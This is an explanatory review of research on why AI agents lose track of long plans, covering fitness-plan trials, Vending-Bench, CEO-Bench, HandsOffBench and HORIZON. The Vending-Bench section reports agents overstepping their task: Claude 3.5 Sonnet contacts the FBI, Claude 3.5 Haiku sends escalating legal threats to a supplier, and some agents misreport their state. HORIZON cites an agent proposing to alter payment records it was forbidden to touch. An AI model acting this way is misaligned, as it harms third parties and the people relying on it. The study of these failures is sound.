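The closed models' first plans failed more often than they passed, as the single-reply and next-step explanations predict. The revision scores were far lower still, which seems to favour the explanations based on memory, time and feedback.

The open models wrote worse first plans than the closed ones, passing 21% of the time, but did better on revisions, averaging just under 10% compared with about 5%. DeepSeek V3.1 and MiMo V2.5 account for that lead, since the other five open models also averaged about 5%. A model that makes fewer tool calls has fewer revisions to get wrong, so part of the difference between models may come from how soon they stop.

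### How the scoring lowers the revision scores

A task passes the revision stage only if every revision meets every criterion, so failures compound, as small errors do in a long task. GPT-5.6 Terra's first plans passed 60.3% of the time. If each revision were equally likely to pass, independently of the others, all of them would pass in only 13% of tasks with four revisions. The model's actual score was 13.7%. The drop from 60% to 14% is therefore not evidence that the model is worse at revising plans than at writing them.

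Like the revision score, the tool-call score requires every call in a task to be right. Each call also leads to a revision, so the two stages offer about the same number of chances to fail. On preferences alone, GPT-5.6 Terra passed 86% of tasks for its tool calls and 34% for its revisions. Across all 15 models, the averages were 78% and 19%. Repeated chances to fail can't explain a gap that large.

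If a task had five tool calls and five revisions, GPT-5.6 Terra's scores would mean that it handled preferences correctly in about 97% of individual calls and 81% of individual revisions. It did so in 79% of its first plans. On these assumptions, a revision is much harder than a tool call but about as hard as a first plan. This is plausible because a plan has to reflect every preference, while a call needs only the relevant ones.

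Lai and colleagues also sorted two models' errors by type. Among the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro failed, it lost the goal or the criteria for success in 7.5% of first plans and 86% of the time at the revision stage. Errors of logic, such as impossible steps, rose from 47% to 94%. These figures also exaggerate the change, because several revisions give more opportunities for each kind of error. Even so, the goal was nearly always in DeepSeek's first plan and usually disappeared from a later version.

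The low revision scores count against the view that assistants mainly lack a clock or a memory. The tasks don't span real weeks. The model works in one continuous run with the user's whole record available, gets the result of each call immediately, and has to reopen the plan every time. An assistant helping with a real plan over several weeks would rarely have all these advantages. The models still often damaged their plans when they changed them, so a weekly timer and a saved record would not be enough for models like these.

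### What memory methods changed

Lai and colleagues then tried six ways to help two smaller models follow user preferences. The simplest was a fixed reminder to follow them at each stage. Two methods searched the record for the three most relevant exchanges, and one of these added a short profile of the user. The other three used a fuller memory: summaries of past exchanges, a profile combined with outside knowledge, or a profile the model updated after every turn.

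The table gives the scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each cell shows first plan, then all revisions, then tool calls.

| Help given | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None, full record only | 4.1%, 6.2%, 90.7% | 17.8%, 2.1%, 93.5% |
| Reminder | 7.5%, 6.9%, 69.9% | 30.1%, 13.0%, 63.0% |
| Search | 13.7%, 3.4%, 75.3% | 34.3%, 3.4%, 92.6% |
| Search and profile | 29.5%, 7.5%, 69.2% | 30.8%, 4.1%, 87.3% |
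| Summaries | 26.0%, 14.4%, 71.3% | 39.0%, 1.4%, 92.4% |
| Profile and outside knowledge | 42.7%, 20.6%, 82.9% | 46.6%, 1.4%, 83.7% |
| Self-updated profile | 39.0%, 21.9%, 70.6% | 28.8%, 3.4%, 86.9% |

Every method improved the first plans. The best method improved Gemini's tenfold, so the model had failed on many of its drafts because it didn't pick out or use what the record implied about the user. A poor first draft can therefore also result from a memory problem, which makes first drafts a less clean test of the explanations.

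The fuller memories also more than doubled Gemini's revision score, and the two kinds of profile more than tripled it. They barely changed DeepSeek's score, with differences of only a handful of tasks. The plain reminder added no information about the user but helped DeepSeek's revisions more than any memory method did, which suggests that DeepSeek already had the information it needed and wasn't using it.

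All six methods made both models worse at putting preferences into tool calls. In the worst case, the reminder cut DeepSeek's score from 93.5% to 63.0%. So none of the methods improved all three stages, and a developer who added one to an assistant might get a better plan that the assistant carried out less faithfully. Lai and colleagues tried the methods only on these two small models, whose opposite results for revisions are a reason not to generalise from either.

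### Plans that nobody revised

Trials with people have mostly tested the first draft of a plan. In two of them, researchers in the Philippines asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a plan only once, and the participants followed it to the end.

In *The AI coach*, Masagca (2025) compared two five-week programmes of bodyweight exercise for 87 untrained students, one written by ChatGPT and one human-made. The prompt specified three sessions a week of 60 to 90 minutes at an intensity suited to beginners. ChatGPT gave a single session of three circuits, to be repeated throughout the programme, and advised adding 10–20% more repetitions or sets every two weeks. The human-made programme set out the progression, starting with push-ups against a wall and reaching ordinary push-ups in week 5.

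After five weeks, the groups as a whole differed on one of five fitness tests. Average heart rate after three minutes of stepping was 155 beats a minute in the ChatGPT group and 105 in the other. But the averages were 146 and 115 before training, so more than half the gap was there from the start. Masagca did not assign the students to groups at random. The men on the human-made programme also did better at holding a sitting position against a wall. Women didn't improve significantly on any test in either group. Masagca credits ChatGPT's plan with better core endurance, yet the average time participants could hold a plank fell among both the men and the women who followed it.

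In *A 10-Week Large Language Model-Generated (LLM) Versus Human-Made Volleyball Training Program*, Pajo, Rabuya and colleagues (2026) did much the same with 43 college volleyball players. This time, ChatGPT's plan was properly structured, with four weeks for strength, four for explosive power and two for peak performance. Its closing notes included a recommendation to check jump height regularly, but nothing about what to change if it did not improve.

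Players on the human-made plan raised their average two-legged vertical jump from 61 to 68 cm, while those on ChatGPT's plan went from 60 to 62 cm. The final difference between the groups was borderline significant (p = .05). On the other five jumps, the groups finished with similar results. With six comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance. In the standing long jump, ChatGPT's group gained 23 cm and the other group 8 cm, though neither gain was statistically significant.

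The two human-made plans weren't written for these participants either. They came from earlier studies, and the researchers had shortened one from ten weeks to five and the other from 12 weeks to ten. ChatGPT's plans did no better overall than these adapted plans and were worse in places, which suggests that its drafts had real faults. However, this finding applies only to an early ChatGPT model.

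In a third trial, by Genç and colleagues, twenty untrained men either followed a GPT-4 plan or worked with a personal trainer who adjusted the training as they went. The trainer's group improved on every measure of strength and body composition, while the GPT-4 group improved significantly only in the left arm. Of the three trials, this one had the clearest result against an AI plan, and it was the one in which the human plan could change. But the trainer also watched the men exercise, corrected them and expected them to turn up. To measure the effect of revision alone, researchers would have to give two groups the same first plan and revise it for only one.

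### Why two reviews disagree

Two systematic reviews published in 2026 draw different lessons from this research. *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies and concludes that language models cannot safely replace professionals. Its abstract states that AI plans were inferior to human experts' plans in five of six trials, but its own results show that only three of the six compared an AI plan with a human-made one. The AI plan did worse in all three.

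| People | Model | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 untrained students | ChatGPT 3.5 | 5 weeks | Human-made plan | AI worse on some tests |
| 43 volleyball players | ChatGPT 3.5 | 10 weeks | Human-made plan | AI worse on one of six jumps |
| 20 untrained men | GPT-4 | — | Personal trainer | AI worse |
| 30 blind students with flat feet | Unclear | 6 weeks | Ordinary PE lessons | AI better |
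| 9 overweight students | ChatGPT 4.0 | 8 weeks | No programme | AI better |
| 10 swimmers | GPT-4o | — | Same model without a search tool | Better technique with the tool |

The two lengths are missing because He and colleagues don't give them. In the eight-week trial, six students followed the plan and three did nothing, so the trial shows little except that exercise helps.

Liu, Huang and Shen (2026) reach a milder conclusion in *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*, which covers 64 studies. They report that AI plans can improve flexibility, strength and endurance, and that some are comparable to human-designed plans or hard to tell apart from them. Only two of the studies were randomised trials, and 31 were one-off assessments, mostly by experts. The finding that some AI plans match human ones comes from people judging the plans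 on paper, not following them.

Both reviews use the calisthenics and volleyball trials, but He and colleagues emphasise that the human-made plan did better, while Liu and colleagues also count the improvement within the AI group as a gain. Both results can be true, since beginners are likely to get fitter on almost any regular programme. For the same reason, the within-group gains are weak evidence that a plan is good. The between-group differences are small, and the groups weren't randomly assigned. Liu and colleagues also find that AI plans adapt poorly to the individual and handle progression less well than coaches' plans.

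He and colleagues attribute the poor results to AI plans often being static and not adjusting the training to how the person responds. They treat this as a shortcoming of language models. In the two Philippine trials, though, the researchers made the plans static by asking ChatGPT for a plan once and never reporting back to it. The human-made plans were just as fixed.

Their evidence of unsafe advice is a more serious point against first drafts, because careful revision later wouldn't help someone whom the plan injures in week 1. They found safety flaws in 14 of the 24 studies. One plan prescribed heavy lifting and rapid head movements for a hypothetical patient with diabetic eye disease, which could have caused a detached retina.

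### A half marathon with ChatGPT

*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (Lee, 2025) describes the closest real case to the runner's twelve-week plan. Lee, a 25-year-old who had done some weight training but no regular running, used ordinary ChatGPT to prepare for a half marathon on 28 September 2025. When he started on 25 July, nine weeks before the race, he could run only about 2 km without stopping.

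Lee's opening request covered much of what a coach would normally work out. It gave the race date, a target of under 2 hours 15 minutes, his height and weight, and his availability of 30 to 90 minutes on four or five days a week. It also asked ChatGPT to manage the long-term plan, provide weekly summaries, and suggest how to make up for missed sessions. Lee then wrote to it four or five times a week, usually starting with a screenshot of his latest run and adding how tired or sore he was. ChatGPT changed the plan in response, for example by moving a fast run to Thursday because he was tired.

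Lee finished the race at about 6 minutes 30 seconds per kilometre, or roughly 2 hours 17 minutes in total. He just missed his target, but improved greatly on July, when he had managed 2 km at 7 minutes 54 seconds per kilometre.

Lee's study doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was better than a table from a running website. A novice who trains for nine weeks and loses 4 or 5 kg will usually get faster, and the study had no second runner for comparison. Lee also wrote the study about himself, which gave him an unusual reason to keep reporting. One adjustment he records, spreading missed runs over later days, would be risky for a runner returning from two weeks of illness.

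The case does show that a general-purpose chatbot in 2025 could keep revising a plan for the same race over nine weeks. This is hard to explain if models can write only for the moment. It fits the view that plans lapse because nobody brings the assistant back to them, since Lee supplied the reminders, dates and results himself. The weakest point he found in the arrangement also fits this view. ChatGPT encouraged him when he asked, but he was least likely to ask when his motivation was low.

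### Four weeks with and without a language model

Bloom, an iPhone app for getting people to exercise more, does some of the work that Lee did. Its chatbot coach, Beebo, first talks with the user about their goals and circumstances, then helps set a plan for each week. The app reads activity data from the user's watch or other wearable device, sends messages without waiting for the user to write, and checks in regularly. A user who can't manage Thursday's walk can tell Beebo, which edits the plan.

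In *Bloom*, Jörke, Genç and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to use either an app with a language model or a version of it without the model for four weeks. Both versions had goals, weekly plans, activity tracking, notifications and a picture of a garden that grows as the user makes progress.

Both groups became significantly more active than before the study, and the number of people reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The language model gave no clear advantage in activity, but its plans were more varied and personal, and people completed slightly more of what those plans contained. The people who used it also spent over five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more, and were kinder to themselves about missed goals.

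Jörke and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too early to establish a difference in activity between the groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group without an app, and people who join an exercise study may become more active whatever they are given. Still, the result suggests that a weekly plan, a record of what the person did and a well-timed notification may provide much of what keeps someone active, even without a language model.

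The researchers think the changes in attitude may matter more over a longer period, because enjoyment and a forgiving response to setbacks help people keep up a habit, but four weeks was too short to find out. Bloom's plans also ran week to week and aimed for a general level of activity, so a user who missed a week could start again on Monday with nothing lost. The half-marathon runner who misses two weeks has to work out what can still be done before 28 March.

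## What happens over months of simulated work

Trials with people take as long as the plans they test, so few run for more than a couple of months. In a simulation, an agent can make several months' worth of decisions in a day, and researchers can read every message it wrote.

Agents often do badly in these simulations, for reasons that are hard to tell apart. An agent may lose coherence, acting on a wrong picture of its situation or dropping its goal. It may keep track of everything but follow a poor strategy. Or the length of the work may itself cause the failure, so that an agent fails late in a project at a task it could have done in isolation. Better notes could help an agent that has lost track, but an agent with a poor strategy would only follow that strategy more closely.

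### A vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), one of the first tests of this kind, had each agent run a very simple business, a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and collect the takings. A second agent stood in for the person who would physically stock the machine. Each use of a tool advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

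The table shows some results from five runs per model. Final worth is the total of cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale price.

| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | Still selling on day 67 |
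| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet earned more on average than the person, who had five hours and no practice, but in one run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed.

Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told a second agent to stock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent could have solved the problem by checking again that evening.

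In Vending-Bench, models run a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then reported a cybercrime to the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived, and then sent the supplier increasingly wild legal threats, eventually allowing one second to reply. o3-mini also mistook a pending delivery for a completed one, and then spent about 1,300 messages describing its tools instead of using them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

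These agents treated an expected event as one that had happened. They had the date, so the lack of a clock doesn't explain the mistake. An assistant would make the same mistake if it read "13.6 km" beside week 6 of the half-marathon plan and assumed that the runner had run it.

The loops that followed also resemble the results of the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. But a few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then looked at an old delivery email and found that the email had arrived after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

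### Whether the agents ran out of memory

The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, although they could save notes and search them. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the date this window filled up and the date sales stopped. If lost information caused the failures, sales should have stopped around when the window filled up or later. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window was full, on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

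Nine averages are too few to establish much. The late failures are also weak evidence against a memory problem. An agent begins to lose old messages only once its context window is full, so a collapse 51 days later could still have resulted from losing something important.

Haiku stopped selling on day 8, on average, but its context window didn't fill until day 32, so it still had its whole history when it went wrong. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than agents with smaller ones. Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never reread the summaries.

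The failures of early 2025 therefore fit a loss of coherence better than a loss of memory. The agent often had the facts it needed, but it had misinterpreted them and did not check its interpretation.

### A year with the vending machine

Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, later made the business harder to run. Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2 as a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end, averaged over five runs. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a further version, the Arena, in which several agents, each with one machine, compete with each other.

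Claude Fable 5 turned its $500 into about $5,700. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that the model's balance, averaged over five runs, was unsteady at first and then grew steadily as the agent restocked and sold. The average could hide one bad run, but if several had ended in loops like Sonnet's, the balance would probably have levelled off. The best models of mid-2026 therefore seem to have largely overcome that problem.

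The agents still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, 11 times what Fable 5 made. No real person earned that amount, so the true gap could be quite different. But a gap anywhere near that size, in an agent that keeps trading all year, suggests poor strategy, which could mean selling the wrong drinks or charging the wrong prices.

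In this simulation, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. High scores could then partly measure skill at persuading another model. They designed their own simulation to calculate almost all outcomes from fixed rules instead.

### A software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a fictional company that sells software by subscription. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 days. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent writes Python code to use 34 tools, including ones for setting prices, buying advertising and funding research. It can also search a database of the company's records.

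The simulation has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. The agent never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to work this out from sales, cancellations, support requests and social media posts.

Many decisions also take weeks to show their full effect. If the agent cuts its spending on customer support, its cash improves the same day. Over the next few weeks, unsolved problems build up, and some customers cancel when their next monthly bill is due. The cancellations damage the company's reputation, so new customers arrive more slowly. An agent that judged the cut by the first week's cash would think it had worked.

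Meanwhile, competitors keep improving, and customers come to expect more. Competitors quickly match general product improvements but are slower to match improvements made for one group of customers.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows the final cash from the best run for each of seven models, and the result of a simple program that uses no language model.

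| Model | Best final cash | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 | 36 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | — | 500 |

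Only the first three models ever finished with more money than they started with. Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash never went bankrupt but lost most of their money.

GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one of its three runs and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so the table overstates what to expect from a single run. All three runs used the same random seed, which fixes much of the simulator's randomness, so the difference probably came mainly from the model's own choices.

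### Spending now to earn later

In Fable 5's best run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 because the model was spending on advertising, development and computing capacity. An agent that always chose the action with the best immediate result would have avoided most of this spending, so the strongest models are not simply greedy in the sense that critics of step-by-step reasoning use.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more as the critics described. It repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Each choice looked safe for that week, but even its best run ended with only about $71,000.

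The models also differed in how they used what they learned. Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors copy more slowly, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three of the weaker models, and put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group.

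These comparisons suggest that the better models did well partly because they understood the business better. An agent could remember every figure in its database and still spend its development money on the wrong things. But the comparisons cover only a few models, and the better ones may have done well for other reasons.

Even in some successful runs, the company lost all its customers. In its best run, Opus 4.8 built up a large number of customers, then became more passive and had none left midway through the simulation. Sol had no customers left by day 420. Fable 5 had fewer customers than Opus 4.8 at first but kept them until the last week, and it was still changing its plan late in the run.

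### The program that beat every model

The rule-based program finished with more cash than any model. Its strategy can be described in a short paragraph, and it does no market research, doesn't negotiate, and never reads social media.

The program offers three subscriptions, at $12, $25 and $55, and never changes the prices. It chooses one group of customers and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising to that group through the channel that works best. It spends $200 a day on general development and five cents a day per subscriber on support, with a minimum of $100 a day for support. Once a week, it adjusts computing capacity by at most one level to match recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising.

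The program spends aggressively from the start. Development and advertising together cost $6,950 a day, so without any income it would reach its $100,000 limit in a little over four months, even before paying for support and computing. It keeps spending after an early loss because its rules don't change its behavior until cash is nearly gone. About 97% of its development money goes to its chosen group, a higher share than even Fable 5's.

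The program can't lose coherence the way an agent can, since it has no goal to forget and can't invent an explanation for a late delivery. Its success shows that a company in this simulation can make $15.76 million without clever analysis or much adjustment, as long as it chooses its customers well and keeps investing in them. This is evidence that the models' main problem was strategy.

But the comparison was unfair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program in the same simulated world, with the same seed as the models' runs, and reported the best one. The program also reads the simulator's own table of how well each advertising channel works, which the models had to spend time and money inferring from sales.

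A fairer test would fix the program's settings in advance and run it with new seeds, and the program might do much worse. The existing comparison shows that a simple strategy is good enough, but not that it is easy to discover. The runner has an advantage over these agents because coaches already know roughly how to prepare a beginner for a half marathon. An assistant can start with a standard plan and use its own judgement only in the weeks when something goes wrong.

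The best possible result may also be much higher than the program's. Chen and colleagues give a loose estimate of $2.2 billion, which assumes, among other things, that the company could win and keep all 26 groups of customers.

### A shorter game and a harness that forgets

Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to make as much cash as possible by then. None of the models they tried finished above its starting balance, which suggests that length is not the main difficulty.

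The paper concludes that current models have trouble coordinating decisions even towards a near goal. That may be true, but 50 days is a short time in which to make a new company profitable. In Fable 5's most successful run, the balance on day 30 was still far below where it started. A well-run company might be in the same position on day 50, so it's unclear whether this result reflects poor strategy or slow returns.

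Changing conditions had a clearer effect. Removing the competitor from Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs made the task much easier. Without a competitor, a plan that worked in the first month is more likely to keep working, and the agent has less need to notice rising customer expectations. This is some evidence that revising a strategy is a separate difficulty from choosing the first one.

The harness also tested memory by wiping the conversation at the start of each simulated week, keeping only the instructions and a file of notes the agent had written. This happened about 70 times over 500 days. Fable 5 could still adjust its strategy near the end, so a model can keep a long plan going without the conversation history, at least when it writes its own notes and has a database to consult.

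Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that these harnesses' instructions are too closely tailored to programming. The harnesses differed in both their instructions and their handling of memory, so the comparison can't show how much the weekly wipe helped or harmed the agents. Still, the results show that a strong model can manage a business badly in a harness that works well for it in coding.

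### The same subtask alone and inside a project

*AutoVend* points out that a final result says little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A bankruptcy on day 190 might result from a forgotten bill, a bad strategy chosen on day 1, or a slow decline in the quality of the agent's work. To isolate the effect of a run's length, researchers need to keep the work the same and change only what comes before it.

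*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 everyday projects, which are closer to what people ask assistants for and were collected from people with varied backgrounds. An agent works without human help in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and a project can take thousands of steps. Later subtasks depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. Programs and written marking guides are used to check the final state of the applications and the files the agent made against an average of 195 criteria per project.

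The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No model finished a whole project with either harness.

The second result, that none of the 32 projects was finished, is roughly what one would expect from the subtask scores. If each project had five subtasks and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would finish a whole project less than 1% of the time and would have about a 76% chance of finishing none of the 32. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that long projects cause any extra difficulty.

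In the comparison relevant to project length, agents attempted some of the subtasks both separately and as part of the full project, with the same scoring criteria. They did substantially worse on the subtasks within the full project.

This is stronger evidence about the effect of length than METR's time horizons. The subtask stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain why an agent that can do it in isolation fails at it in the middle of a project.

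It is less certain what an agent has lost by the time it reaches a late subtask. It has a long history to search and may have forgotten a requirement. It may also be working from a wrong figure or a bad decision it made earlier, whereas an agent given the same subtask separately presumably starts with correct material. An earlier mistake could make the agent fail even if it is working just as well as before.

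Researchers could separate the effect of a long history from the effect of inherited mistakes by giving an agent a long history in which all the earlier work is correct. Length would be the likely cause if the agent still did worse, while a recovery would suggest that inherited mistakes explain more of the drop. Sinha and colleagues did something similar with running totals, but an everyday project can go wrong in many more ways.

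A user would catch some of these mistakes. Someone who asked an assistant to arrange a family trip would probably notice a hotel booked for the wrong month before the assistant booked the flights. HandsOffBench measures how agents do without that help, so its scores probably understate what an assistant and an attentive user can finish together.

### How failures change as tasks get longer

Another way to study length is to make a task longer in small stages and see what goes wrong at each one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark called HORIZON, collecting more than 3,100 runs from 2025 versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

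A task's length here is the smallest number of actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. If an agent needs 50 because it keeps pressing the wrong button, the task still counts as eight actions long, so inefficiency doesn't make a short task look long.

To lengthen a task, the researchers either added necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or joined separate tasks together. Success usually held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks.

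If independent errors were the only cause of failure, an agent that completes 80% of single tasks would complete 64% of pairs and 51% of groups of three, so its success rate would drop most with the first added tasks. A success rate that holds steady and then falls suddenly suggests that something else goes wrong once a task passes a certain length.

Wang and colleagues defined seven kinds of failure, which can overlap in the same run. Planning errors include doing steps in a bad order. Memory failures occur when the system has dropped information from the context window, or when the information is still there but the agent ignores it. The paper's example is an agent that was told never to touch a company's payment records but later proposed changing them during a routine clean-up.

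The researchers report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. An early mistake in a plan is especially harmful because later steps build on it. This finding supports both the view that models choose steps badly and the view that they lose information. The balance between the two problems may depend on the task.

A language model did most of the labelling by reading the record of each failed run and assigning the kinds of failure. The researchers checked its labels against one person's on 40 failed runs and found a kappa score of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement. The score between two experts who labelled a set of 40 runs was lower, at 0.61.

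The automatic labels closely match one expert's judgment, but another expert might have labeled some failures differently. The check also covered only 40 runs from a collection of more than 3,100. It's particularly hard to say where a failure started when a forgotten instruction leads to a bad plan, because the failure could reasonably be labeled as either forgetting or bad planning.

The rise in memory failures is also partly a matter of definition. An agent can't run out of context on a three-step task, and the researchers describe forgetting and memory limits as problems found mainly in long tasks. Across tasks of all lengths, memory failures and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of failures. The paper's main chart divides failures by type of task rather than length, which makes it hard to judge how large the shift was.

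Wang and colleagues also argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. They can't really test this with their data, because all the models came from the same period. Fable 5's steadier vending-machine results are a reason to doubt the stronger forms of the claim.

### Simulated days and real weeks

The best explanation seems to depend on the age of the model and the kind of work. Lost coherence explains the failures in the vending-machine simulations of early 2025, where one late delivery could end a business. Poor strategy better explains the remaining gap in Vending-Bench 2 and much of the weak performance in CEO-Bench, though CEO-Bench also punishes agents that fail to adapt. HandsOffBench gives the best evidence that length itself hurts performance. HORIZON points to a mixture of bad planning and poor use of memory, but its evidence is less certain because of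 how the researchers labelled the failures.

None of these tests involves real waiting. A run of the original vending-machine benchmark covered months of business in five to ten hours. When the agent chose to wait for the next day, that day began at once with a report of what had sold. In CEO-Bench, the agent moves the simulation on to the next week.

The difference between simulated and real time may matter less than it seems, because a model could receive the same input in either case if the software supplies the date, the notes and the latest results. The simulations also reproduce an important feature of slow feedback, which is that an agent has to make several more decisions before the effects of the first appear.

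But a simulation always supplies those things, unlike a plain chat. The agent in CEO-Bench doesn't depend on somebody reopening the conversation. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues make a similar distinction in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, noting that the long jobs agents can now do, such as moving a large program to a new system, mostly take place "in a single sustained sitting".

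The people in the simulations are also easier to deal with. A simulated customer leaves a record of every purchase and cancellation, but a runner may leave no record. An agent could therefore run a software company profitably for 500 simulated days without having to find out why someone has stopped replying.
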